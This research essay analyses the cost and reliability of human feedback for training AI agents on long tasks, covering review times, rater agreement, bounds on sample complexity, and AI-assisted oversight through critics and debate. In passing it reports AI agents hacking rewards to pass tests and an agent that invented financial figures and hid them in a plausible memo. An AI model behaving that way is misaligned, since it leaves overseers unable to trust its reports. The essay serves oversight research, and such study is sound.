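The measurement comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience contributed tasks from their own jobs, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. Other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and wrote detailed reasons for their choices.

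The 220 tasks that OpenAI published took an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review, so review took 27% as long as the work. At median wages for these occupations, that is $361 for the work and $86 for the review, or about $47 an hour for the reviewer. Software recorded the review times, but the professionals estimated their own task times, and other experts checked those estimates. OpenAI's paper also gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same tasks, which would lower the share to 19%.

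The 109 minutes is how long an expert took to grade a task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that the average across all comparisons was over an hour. An expert who returns to a task has already read the request and its reference files, so later comparisons are probably quicker. A developer could save time by asking the same expert to judge several outputs for each task. But the reward model might learn less this way, since Hou and colleagues found that a reward model learned more from new mathematics questions than from extra solutions to old ones.

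Measuring a single AI took nine comparisons on each task, or 1,980 in all. At just one hour per comparison, that is a tenth of the hours of human feedback that went into InstructGPT.

Review can also take more time than the AI saves. GPT-4o finished the tasks 327 times as fast as the professionals, but experts preferred its work only 12.5% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that an expert who reviewed each of its outputs and redid the ones that weren't good enough would spend more time than they would doing all the work without AI.

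### Reading recordings of AI agents

When an AI agent operates a computer, the person judging it may have to review its steps as well as the result. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), annotators read recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop programs. The recordings had up to 100 steps, each with a screenshot, an action and the agent's reasoning. Three annotators independently read each of 1,128 recordings in full and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked.

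The labelling took roughly 800 human hours, or about 43 minutes per recording. Each recording was read three times, so one reading took less than about 14 minutes on average, since the 800 hours also include later rounds of review. A pass or fail verdict alone would have been quicker, because the annotators also had to explain each verdict, rate the successful runs for efficiency and classify the errors in the failed ones. Sun and colleagues did not time people doing the same tasks, so their data give no share to compare with the 27%.

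Disagreement added to the time, because the three annotators split on a quarter of the recordings and two senior reviewers then had to examine each of these together. Failed runs were also much longer than successful ones, so raters have the most to read in the recordings where they most need to find a mistake.

### Agreement depends on the question

Pairs of OSReward annotators gave the same verdict 83.3% of the time. Agreement was higher in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in everyday computer work such as auditing a person's subscriptions. The runs averaged about 60 steps. Pairs of graduate students judged whether each agent had completed the whole task, and they agreed in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of cases for the three agents tested this way.

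These percentages are high partly because two of the agents rarely succeeded. When nearly every run fails, two people who usually answer "failed" will agree on most runs by chance. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88, which is still high. For the agent with 98.6% agreement, kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.

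People agree much less about where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that no later step repaired. Two annotators named the same step in 40.3% of 310 pairs, came within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. They agreed 66.1% of the time about which part of the AI system was responsible.

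The runs averaged 156 steps, so two people guessing at random would almost never have picked the same step. The question is hard because an annotator has to notice an error in the final output, find the step where it entered and confirm that no later step fixed it. In one run, an AI travel planner used the price of one night's lodging as the price of two. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the wrong price in place.

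The two studies used different agents and tasks, so the type of question may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who wants reliable labels has a reason to ask only whether the task was done. But a yes or no gives very little information about a run that may represent hours of work.

### What random disagreement costs

When raters make random errors, a developer needs more labels to learn the same thing. Suppose each rater picks the better of two outputs with probability q, and one rater's errors are independent of another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

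a = q² + (1 − q)²

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2q − 1)²

Now suppose a developer wants to know which of two AIs does better work. Count each vote for the first AI as +1 and each vote for the second as −1, then average n votes. Since each wrong vote cancels a right one, errors shrink the expected average by a factor of 2q − 1. But if the two AIs are closely matched, the random scatter of the average stays near 1/√n however careful the raters are. To make the smaller average stand out from the scatter as clearly as before, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(2q − 1)², which equals

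1/(2a − 1)

Experts in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. The formula then gives q = 82% and a factor of 2.4, so about 2.4 expert votes provide as much information as one perfect label. At $86 each, those votes would cost about $205. If one AI truly does better on 55% of tasks, perfect raters would produce an average vote of +0.10, and with 400 votes that average would be twice its typical scatter. These experts would produce an average of about +0.065, so the developer would need about 950 votes to reach the same ratio.

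The factor is 1.5 at 83% agreement, 5 at 60% and 10 at 55%. The formula applies only roughly to these experts, because the 71% figure counts it as half an agreement when one rater calls a tie and another has a clear preference. The formula also assumes raters err equally often on every pair, but they err more on close pairs, where the answer matters less. Training a reward model also takes more labels when they are noisy, since each one is weaker evidence about the gap between two scores.

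Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest AIs, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. The number of labels needed may therefore rise as AI work approaches expert quality, even if the tasks don't get longer.

Raters do not necessarily disagree more on longer tasks. Raters of Reddit summaries, which take only minutes to compare, agreed 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as experts who spent over an hour on each comparison. The material and the raters were very different, but this evidence suggests that longer tasks cost more mainly because each judgment takes longer.

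### Errors that raters share

The formula covers only random errors. A systematic error, which raters share, can make them agree more often and makes the labels look better than they are.

Hu and colleagues describe an agent that had to audit a user's subscriptions. It skipped seven real payment profiles and invented charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. If the raters had read only the memo and found it plausible, they would all have approved it. Agreement would have been 100% and the formula would have given a factor of 1, but every label would have been wrong, no matter how many the raters gave.

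Errors like this are common in long runs. Mistakes of perception, planning and judging when to stop made up over four-fifths of the failures in the study. They typically stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the last step. Raters who save time by reading less of a recording may therefore make the same errors as each other instead of random ones, and collecting more labels doesn't remove shared errors. The 27% in GDPval is the time taken by a fairly thorough review, and a quicker review may not measure the same thing.

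### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

The table shows the cost of 100,000 comparisons, about one and a half times as many as Stiennon and colleagues used for Reddit summaries. It assumes specialists are paid $90 an hour. The wages in GDPval were lower, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. The last column adds enough labels to make up for 71% agreement.

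| Time per comparison | Hours for 100,000 | Cost with perfect raters | Cost with 71% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1,667 | $150,000 | $360,000 |
| One hour | 100,000 | $9 million | $21 million |
| Twelve hours | 1.2 million | $108 million | $257 million |

Twelve hours is 27% of 44 hours, so the bottom row shows roughly what feedback would cost on tasks that take a person a working week. A leading developer could afford this, since even $257 million is about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. But 1.4 million comparisons, the number Meta collected for Llama 2, would cost $1.5 billion at twelve hours each with perfect raters and $3.6 billion with 71% agreement.

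### If tasks keep getting longer

Week-long tasks are about the limit of what AI can now do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this limit with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success at a task from how long it takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

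Early in 2026, the longest tasks that any measured model could finish were those that take a person about five hours, and the model was Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve hours. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

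A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. Developers have reason to train on tasks near the horizon, because an AI learns little from feedback on tasks it always fails or always completes. If review stays at 27% of task time, one judgment on a 40-hour task takes about 11 hours. A year later, a task equally near the horizon would take 400 hours and judging it would take 108, or nearly three working weeks. Each year, a developer would have to spend ten times as much as the year before to collect the same number of judgments.

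The delay could be as serious as the cost. If each round took 108 working hours, the 313 rounds of judging in Asghari and colleagues' label-saving method would take about 17 years, no matter how many raters worked in parallel.

The horizon's growth rate is better established than its length. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used before its November update, which added longer ones. The likely range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out that the human times for very long tasks are more often guesses.

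In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in either direction would put yearly growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The review time for today's longest tasks could then be anywhere from about 5 to 25 hours.

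Human time is also an uneven guide to how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally difficult for the AIs, so difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The best AIs passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this can't explain their recent progress. But difficulty could also level off over some range of longer tasks, and the time horizon would then grow in jumps.

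### Are long tasks always slow to check?

Review time does not always grow with task time. Most of METR's tasks, for example, have clear success criteria that a program can test, so each attempt at a task that takes a person many hours may need almost no human time to judge.

People still have to check some of the results. METR looks for reward hacks, in which an AI passes the test without doing the task properly, and several people review each run flagged by software or staff. Automatic tests also miss some of what people care about. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than when it is scored by an algorithm.

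Tasks without an automatic test can also be quick to check. If a novel takes 1,000 hours to write, the twenty hours it takes to read and compare two novels are only 2% of that. A year of research may produce a report that takes a day to read. But the reader has to trust that the report describes the research accurately, and the agent that invented its subscription charges also wrote a readable memo.

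The table shows how the cost of 100,000 comparisons by perfect raters at $90 an hour depends on how review time grows with task time. It starts from the 1.8 hours that experts in GDPval took to review 6.7 hours of work. The middle case, which is only an illustration, assumes that review time grows with the square root of task time, so a task that is a hundred times as long takes ten times as long to review.

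| Task length | When AI reaches it on METR's trend | Review stays at 27% of task time | Review grows with the square root | Review stays at 1.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Late 2026 | $97 million | $40 million | $16 million |
| 400 hours | Late 2027 | $970 million | $126 million | $16 million |
| 4,000 hours | Late 2028 | $9.7 billion | $400 million | $16 million |

Patwardhan and colleagues report only average review times, so their results cannot show which column is closest. A study that timed reviewers on tasks of one, ten and a hundred hours would answer much of the question.

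How much longer a judgment takes probably depends on the type of task, and value learning is likely to need the types that take longer to judge. Developers have little need to ask people whether a program passes its tests, but they do need people to judge whether advice was considerate or a plan was worth carrying out. Some of these questions take a long time to answer for reasons unrelated to reading. For example, it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was right.

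AIs are weaker at tasks that call for judgment, though, so they may reach these lengths later than the table suggests. For its November update, METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already said it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If the horizon for judgment-heavy tasks is a tenth of the one for software and grows at the same rate, the costs of reviewing those tasks would follow the same path about a year later.

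## Do longer tasks also need more judgments?

Longer tasks can require more judgments, and each judgment can take longer. How many more are needed depends on what raters judge. In the worst case, when raters compare whole runs (complete attempts at a task) of very unequal quality, the number grows exponentially with the length of the task. If developers pair runs of more similar quality, split runs into segments or collect numerical scores, the proven limits grow much more slowly.

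### One bit for a hundred steps

Suppose two AI agents each take 100 steps to plan a trip, and a rater prefers the first plan. The choice yields at most one bit of information, however long the rater spent on it. The reward model has to spread that bit over 200 steps, most of which probably did not affect the choice. If the second agent lost because it misread a hotel price at step 40, the label does not identify that step as the mistake. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which steps were responsible for an outcome the credit assignment problem.

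The reward model can still find the mistake by combining many comparisons. Misread prices will turn up in many losing runs, alongside different steps each time, so the effects of the other steps average out. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how many separate values the reward model has to learn. For a 100-step task, that is ten if there are ten kinds of action, or a hundred if every step is new.

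Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a formula for this. They assume that an output's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as its politeness or the accuracy of its figures, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model has to learn the d weights from n comparisons. Apart from a small correction term, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

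error ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² × n))

where the error is the typical mistake in the predicted reward gap between two compared outputs, and C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many.

The length of the task enters through γ, which is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap G that the formula allows for:

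γ = 1 / (2 + e^G + e^(−G))

When raters compare whole runs, each run's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. If every step can add the same amount to the gap, G grows in proportion to the number of steps, and γ shrinks exponentially. This worst-case bound gives a number of comparisons that is always enough under the assumptions, but a typical task may need far fewer.

### Why lopsided comparisons teach so little

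The slope of the logistic curve measures how much a rater's choices change when the reward gap changes slightly. The slope is 0.25 for two equally good runs, so improving one of them by 0.1 raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 52.5%. For two runs whose rewards differ by 10, the slope is about 0.000045. Improving the better one by 0.1 raises its chance only from 99.9955% to 99.9959%, so raters would choose almost identically whether the gap was 10 or 11.

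After n comparisons, the typical error in an estimate of the gap is about 1/√(n × slope). Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons if the runs are equal and 2.2 million, or 5,500 times as many, if they differ by ten units. The bound from Zhu and colleagues contains γ², so it would give a ratio of 30 million, which greatly overstates the problem in this simple case.

Careless raters make the problem worse. When one run is much better than another, the only evidence of how much better comes from the rare times a rater picks the worse one. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, random mistakes far outnumber those informative choices, and the same precision takes nearly 3 billion comparisons.

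All of this matters for long tasks only if their reward gaps are larger. Reward gaps are measured by how consistently raters pick the better run, and a gap of ten means they pick the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. If typical gaps grew in proportion to task length, raters would be almost unanimous about long tasks, but the experts in GDPval agreed about as often on long professional tasks as raters did on short Reddit summaries. The experts' agreement rate implies that each is right 82% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.5, where the slope is still 0.15.

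This evidence suggests that the exponential factor is small for the pairs that developers usually collect. It is weaker evidence about the full range of rewards, because GDPval compared professionals with fairly capable AIs, and a disastrous run could be much further from a good one.

### Comparing runs of similar quality

Developers can avoid lopsided comparisons by choosing the opponent as training proceeds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that this removes the exponential factor. Their method has three steps:

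1. Raters compare the answers of the AI in training with those of a fixed opponent, which at first is the starting model.
2. After a set number of comparisons, the improved AI becomes the new opponent.
3. Training starts again against the new opponent, and the cycle repeats.

Even a poor opponent lets the AI improve by at least a certain amount each cycle, so the number of cycles needed is roughly R, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. By the last cycle, the opponent is good enough for close comparisons. The total number of comparisons grows roughly as d × R⁷/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best behaviour.

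R⁷ still grows quickly. At R = 10 it is 10 million, more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) but less than the e²⁰ (485 million) that a γ² term would produce. Li and Yan reduce the dependence on R by comparing successive versions of an AI. When there is no penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour, their bound implies that the number of comparisons grows no faster than R³.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model supplies the second answer in each comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the rater. When both answers came from the latest version of the model, the trained model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time after three rounds. When one answer always came from the starting model, the figure was 89.4%, and the quality of the answers barely changed between the second and third rounds. The experiment used single answers to single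 prompts, and Chen and colleagues leave conversations with several turns to future work, so it does not show how much feedback the method would save on long tasks.

### Cutting a run into segments

Shorter segments also keep reward gaps small. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who gives a thumbs up or down to each of m equal segments of a run. The chance of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. If a segment is long enough for its reward to be very high or very low, the verdict is almost certain and so provides very little information.

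Let H be the number of steps in a run and r the most that any step can add or subtract. Du and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total shortfall from the best behaviour contains the factor

exp(H × r / (2m))

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the hardest cases. For 100 steps worth up to 0.5 each, the factor is 72 billion with one verdict per run and 3.5 with 20. In a simulation with these values and 30,000 runs, the shortfall rose very steeply as the researchers reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1.

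Very short segments are not ideal either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to environments too large to list every situation. In the hardest cases, they prove, the total shortfall over K runs is at least proportional to

exp(H × r / (2m)) × d × √(m × K)

If this limit were exact, the number of runs needed for a given average shortfall would be proportional to m × exp(H × r/m). In the example above, this expression equals 5 × 10²¹ for one segment, 136 for 50 segments and 165 for 100. The fewest runs are needed when each segment can carry about one unit of reward.

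The upper bound that Liu and colleagues prove is smallest when each run is cut into equal segments. The bound contains the square root of a sum, to which each segment contributes 1 divided by its slope. In a run of 100 steps worth up to 0.1 each, two segments of 50 steps contribute about 150 each, or 300 in total. Segments of 90 and 10 steps contribute about 8,105 and 5, which makes the bound at least five times as large. But the analysis treats every step as potentially equally important and every segment as equally easy to judge, and people may find it easier to judge a finished subtask than an arbitrary tenth of the work.

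### Scores in place of verdicts

Du and colleagues prove that the number of segments hardly matters if raters can instead report each segment's total reward as a number, with some random error. More segments give more scores, but each score covers fewer steps and gives less information about the whole run, and the two effects cancel out. Their simulations with 1,000 runs showed the same pattern.

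With scores, the total shortfall over K runs grows roughly as d × √(H × K), and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the hardest cases. If the acceptable shortfall per run stays the same, a task ten times as long takes ten times as many runs. If the acceptable shortfall per run grows in proportion to the task's length, the longer task takes a tenth as many runs as the shorter one, because each long run contains more evidence about the same d features.

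This is the most hopeful result for long tasks, but it relies on strong assumptions about the raters. Their scores have to keep rising as the total reward rises, but a rater using a ten-point scale soon reaches the top. Their errors also have to be random rather than shared.

### How to spend 1,000 hours of judging

Suppose a rater takes an hour to compare two runs of 100 steps, and proportionally less time to compare parts of them. A developer has 1,000 hours of rater time and wants to know how much better one way of working is than another. We assume that the advantage is the same at every step and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the typical error in the estimated gap between two whole runs.

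| What raters compare | Comparisons in 1,000 hours | Error if the true gap is 1 | Error if the true gap is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs of 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.07 | No usable estimate |
| Segments of 10 steps | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Single steps | 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When the gap is small, raters use their time best by comparing whole runs. Each comparison combines a hundred small differences that a rater could hardly see one at a time. Comparing single steps would take about 79 times as many hours to be as precise.

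When the gap is large, there is a 96% chance that raters pick the better run all 1,000 times. The developer then learns which way of working is better but has almost no idea by how much. That may be enough to choose between the two, but not to weigh this advantage against others. Ten-step segments work well here because each has a gap of only one unit.

Segments help less if a single mistake causes the whole gap. Nine of the ten segments would be about even, which would show roughly where the mistake was, but the tenth would still have a gap of ten. The table's figures also hold only if raters can judge a segment without reading what came before. If they needed six minutes of background for each ten-step segment, the budget would cover only 5,000 segments, and the error for the large gap would rise from 0.23 to 0.32.

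### Is it necessary to check every step?

The best-known evidence for judging individual steps comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), people marked whether each step of an AI's solution was correct, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this improved performance by about 8% over training on outcomes alone.

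Lightman and colleagues also compared step labels with outcome labels on the same solutions, using between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Step labels gave better results at every size. A large reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters, and the comparison counted solutions rather than labels or hours. A ten-step solution can have ten step labels but only one outcome label, and a computer can check a final answer with almost no human effort. The experiment therefore shows that step labels give better results from the same number of solutions, but not that they take less labeling effort to reach a given result.

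Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome scores contain nearly as much usable information. They consider a fixed collection of n runs, each with a score for its total reward, and scale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that a reward model trained on these scores predicts an AI's average reward with an error of at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(N/δ) / n)

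where N is the number of reward functions the model could choose from. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the AI encounters any situation and action than the collected runs did.

Totals can reveal the value of individual steps because many runs pass through the same situation. What happens next does not depend on how a run got there, so each early part appears in the data with many different late parts. If the reward model valued an early part too highly, undervaluing one late part could hide the error in one run's total, but not in the totals of all the runs that share that early part.

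By this bound, a task ten times as long needs at most 1,000 times as many scores. Each score might also take ten times as long, so the total scoring time could rise 10,000-fold. This is an upper limit, but even growth slower than exponential can make scoring impractical.

The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. Suppose the trained AI is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 100 actions. If situations recur, C can stay near 2. But a chatbot's situation at any moment includes everything written so far, so two conversations that differ early on never reach the same situation later. Coverage then depends on whole runs, and the ratio can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that generate text token by token. Their result fits robots and other systems that return to the same situations better than an agent writing a long report.

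When the feedback is comparisons instead of scores, their bound on the error is multiplied by V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. They call the exponential part a fundamental feature of the Bradley–Terry model. But their proof covers comparisons that developers collect in advance, and Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential by choosing what to compare against as they collect the feedback.

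Developers can also turn outcomes into step labels without asking people about each step. They let an AI continue many times from the same point and compare the results after a particular action with the average result. Jia and colleagues prove that training on this difference leads to the same best behaviour as the true rewards. This method saves human time if a program can score the outcomes, but otherwise people or a reward model have to judge all the continuations.

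Developers of AI agents have moved towards step labels. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that single rewards and pass-or-fail checks become less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers usually respond by creating signals for individual steps. Chen and colleagues also warn that training and testing an agent with similar step-level signals could hide errors, because both may rest on the same mistaken idea of progress.

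### Judging work that is not finished

A person who judges part of a run has to guess what will happen next. For example, a chess player may prefer a position after capturing the opponent's queen only because it makes winning more likely. A reward model that doesn't account for this could learn that capturing queens is valuable in itself.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) found this effect in people's choices. Where a segment started and ended influenced their preferences independently of the reward within it. Partly for this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated comparisons of whole runs, even though that makes credit assignment harder.

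Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning both things at once. They score a segment as

reward within the segment + expected value of the situation at its end

and fit both parts to the rater's choices. The second part can absorb the rater's mistaken beliefs about the future, which leaves the first part as a record of what the rater wants. They prove that, under their assumptions, the recovered rewards match the person's goals even if those beliefs are wrong.

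In one test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. The method recovered the same goal from both. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons of three-step segments, although the method had only 25 rewards and 25 end values to learn.

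Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the end values by 2, 4 and 8. This could be a problem for long tasks, where most of the value of an early segment lies in what it makes possible later. Comparing only segments that end in the same situation sped up learning, because the end values cancel out. That is easy to arrange on a grid, but two agents working on a software project will rarely end up with exactly the same code.

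Neither this experiment nor Du's measured how the number of human labels grows with the length of a task. Marklund and Van Roy used three-step segments throughout, Du and colleagues kept every run at 100 steps, and both used simulated raters. A direct test would collect human judgments on tasks of several lengths and compare how many labels each length needs to reach the same quality.

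## Can AI assistance keep human judgment affordable on hard tasks?

AI assistance can make human judgments much cheaper. In the clearest case, people helping to train an AI to summarise whole novels made each judgment at less than a fiftieth of the usual cost, because the AI had already condensed the text for them. It is less clear whether cheaper judgments stay accurate. In two recent experiments on debate, where people judge an argument between two AIs, the judges were right 58% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

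### Splitting a task into parts

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. People first train an AI on tasks they can judge unaided. That AI then helps them judge a second AI's work on harder tasks, the second helps with a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating work is usually easier than doing it. They noted that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but that asking for an explanation usually makes evaluation easier than the work again.

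OpenAI tried a simple version on fiction, described by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 in four steps:

1. A program cuts a book into passages, and the model summarises each one.
2. Raters write some summaries themselves and compare pairs of the model's summaries.
3. The program joins about a dozen summaries, and the model condenses them into one. Raters judge the result against the shorter summaries, without reading the book.
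4. The process repeats until a single summary covers the whole book.

Having raters read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment. The saving grows with the length of the book, because the amount a rater reads per judgment stays about the same. Raters also didn't have to cover every part, because after training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, the model could summarise the rest.

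The model wrote summaries as good as a person's for about 5% of the books, and many of its summaries left out important details or missed the broader context. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* began with the 2008 election victory and omitted his childhood, marriage and years in the Senate. A rater who sees only the shorter summaries can't notice what all of them leave out.

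Splitting a task saves much less time if people have to check every part. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 runs of AI research agents, divided into about 8,800 actions and claims. Each check took only 10–20 seconds, but going through them all once took 25–50 hours, or up to two and a half hours per run. A run ten times as long would take about ten times as long to check. Wu and colleagues avoided this by judging only a sample of the parts. A sample can be enough to teach a general skill, but it can easily miss the one step that ruined a particular run.

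### Critiques with real and invented flaws

An AI can also read the work first and point out flaws to the rater. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs and described each bug. They then rated critiques of those programs, partly on whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the ratings.

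Experienced contractors working alone took about 50 minutes to review a program and caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and critiques that listed more problems contained more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented ones.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person with access to the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

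Every invented flaw costs human time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of showing a comment to a programmer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real bug wastes an hour, and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes on top of the time spent checking it. A critic's comment that takes 5 minutes to check is then worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If it takes 30 minutes to check, the chance has to be at least 57%. Critics therefore have to be more precise when their comments take longer to check.

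OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. When they limited the reviewer's computing power, its ability to find known bugs dropped more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

Researchers who label long agent runs use similar help. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), where failed runs averaged 65,100 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 marked likely errors and a person verified them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used the same model to draft labels, but two people reviewed each complete run, so human time still depended on the run's length. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators looked only at runs in which AI judges had flagged an error. This saves more time, but if the judges miss every error in a run, nobody reviews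 it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a feasibility study that even an accurate critique can narrow a review, because it influences which issues people attend to.

### When raters follow the AI

How much an AI assistant helps human raters depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected.

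People had to judge 85% fewer sentences this way, but each remaining sentence took longer. At the raters' speeds, total human time would fall by about three-quarters.

When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Once raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

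Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a case where people helped by an AI were less accurate than the AI alone. They gave 192 people questions on subjects such as medicine and contract law and let them question an AI that they knew was usually right. The participants spent about seven minutes per question and were right 71% of the time, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. A developer would have got more accurate labels, without paying anyone to judge, by accepting the AI's answers. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate where the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

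### Debates with human judges

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018 on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test with human judges. It reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

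Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

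Before the debate, these judges were wrong more often than right, so collecting more of their labels would have strengthened the wrong answers. After the debate, they were right 57.6% of the time, so their errors would eventually average out if they were independent and equally likely on every claim. Even then, the formula for random errors implies that 43 of their labels carry only as much information as one perfect label.

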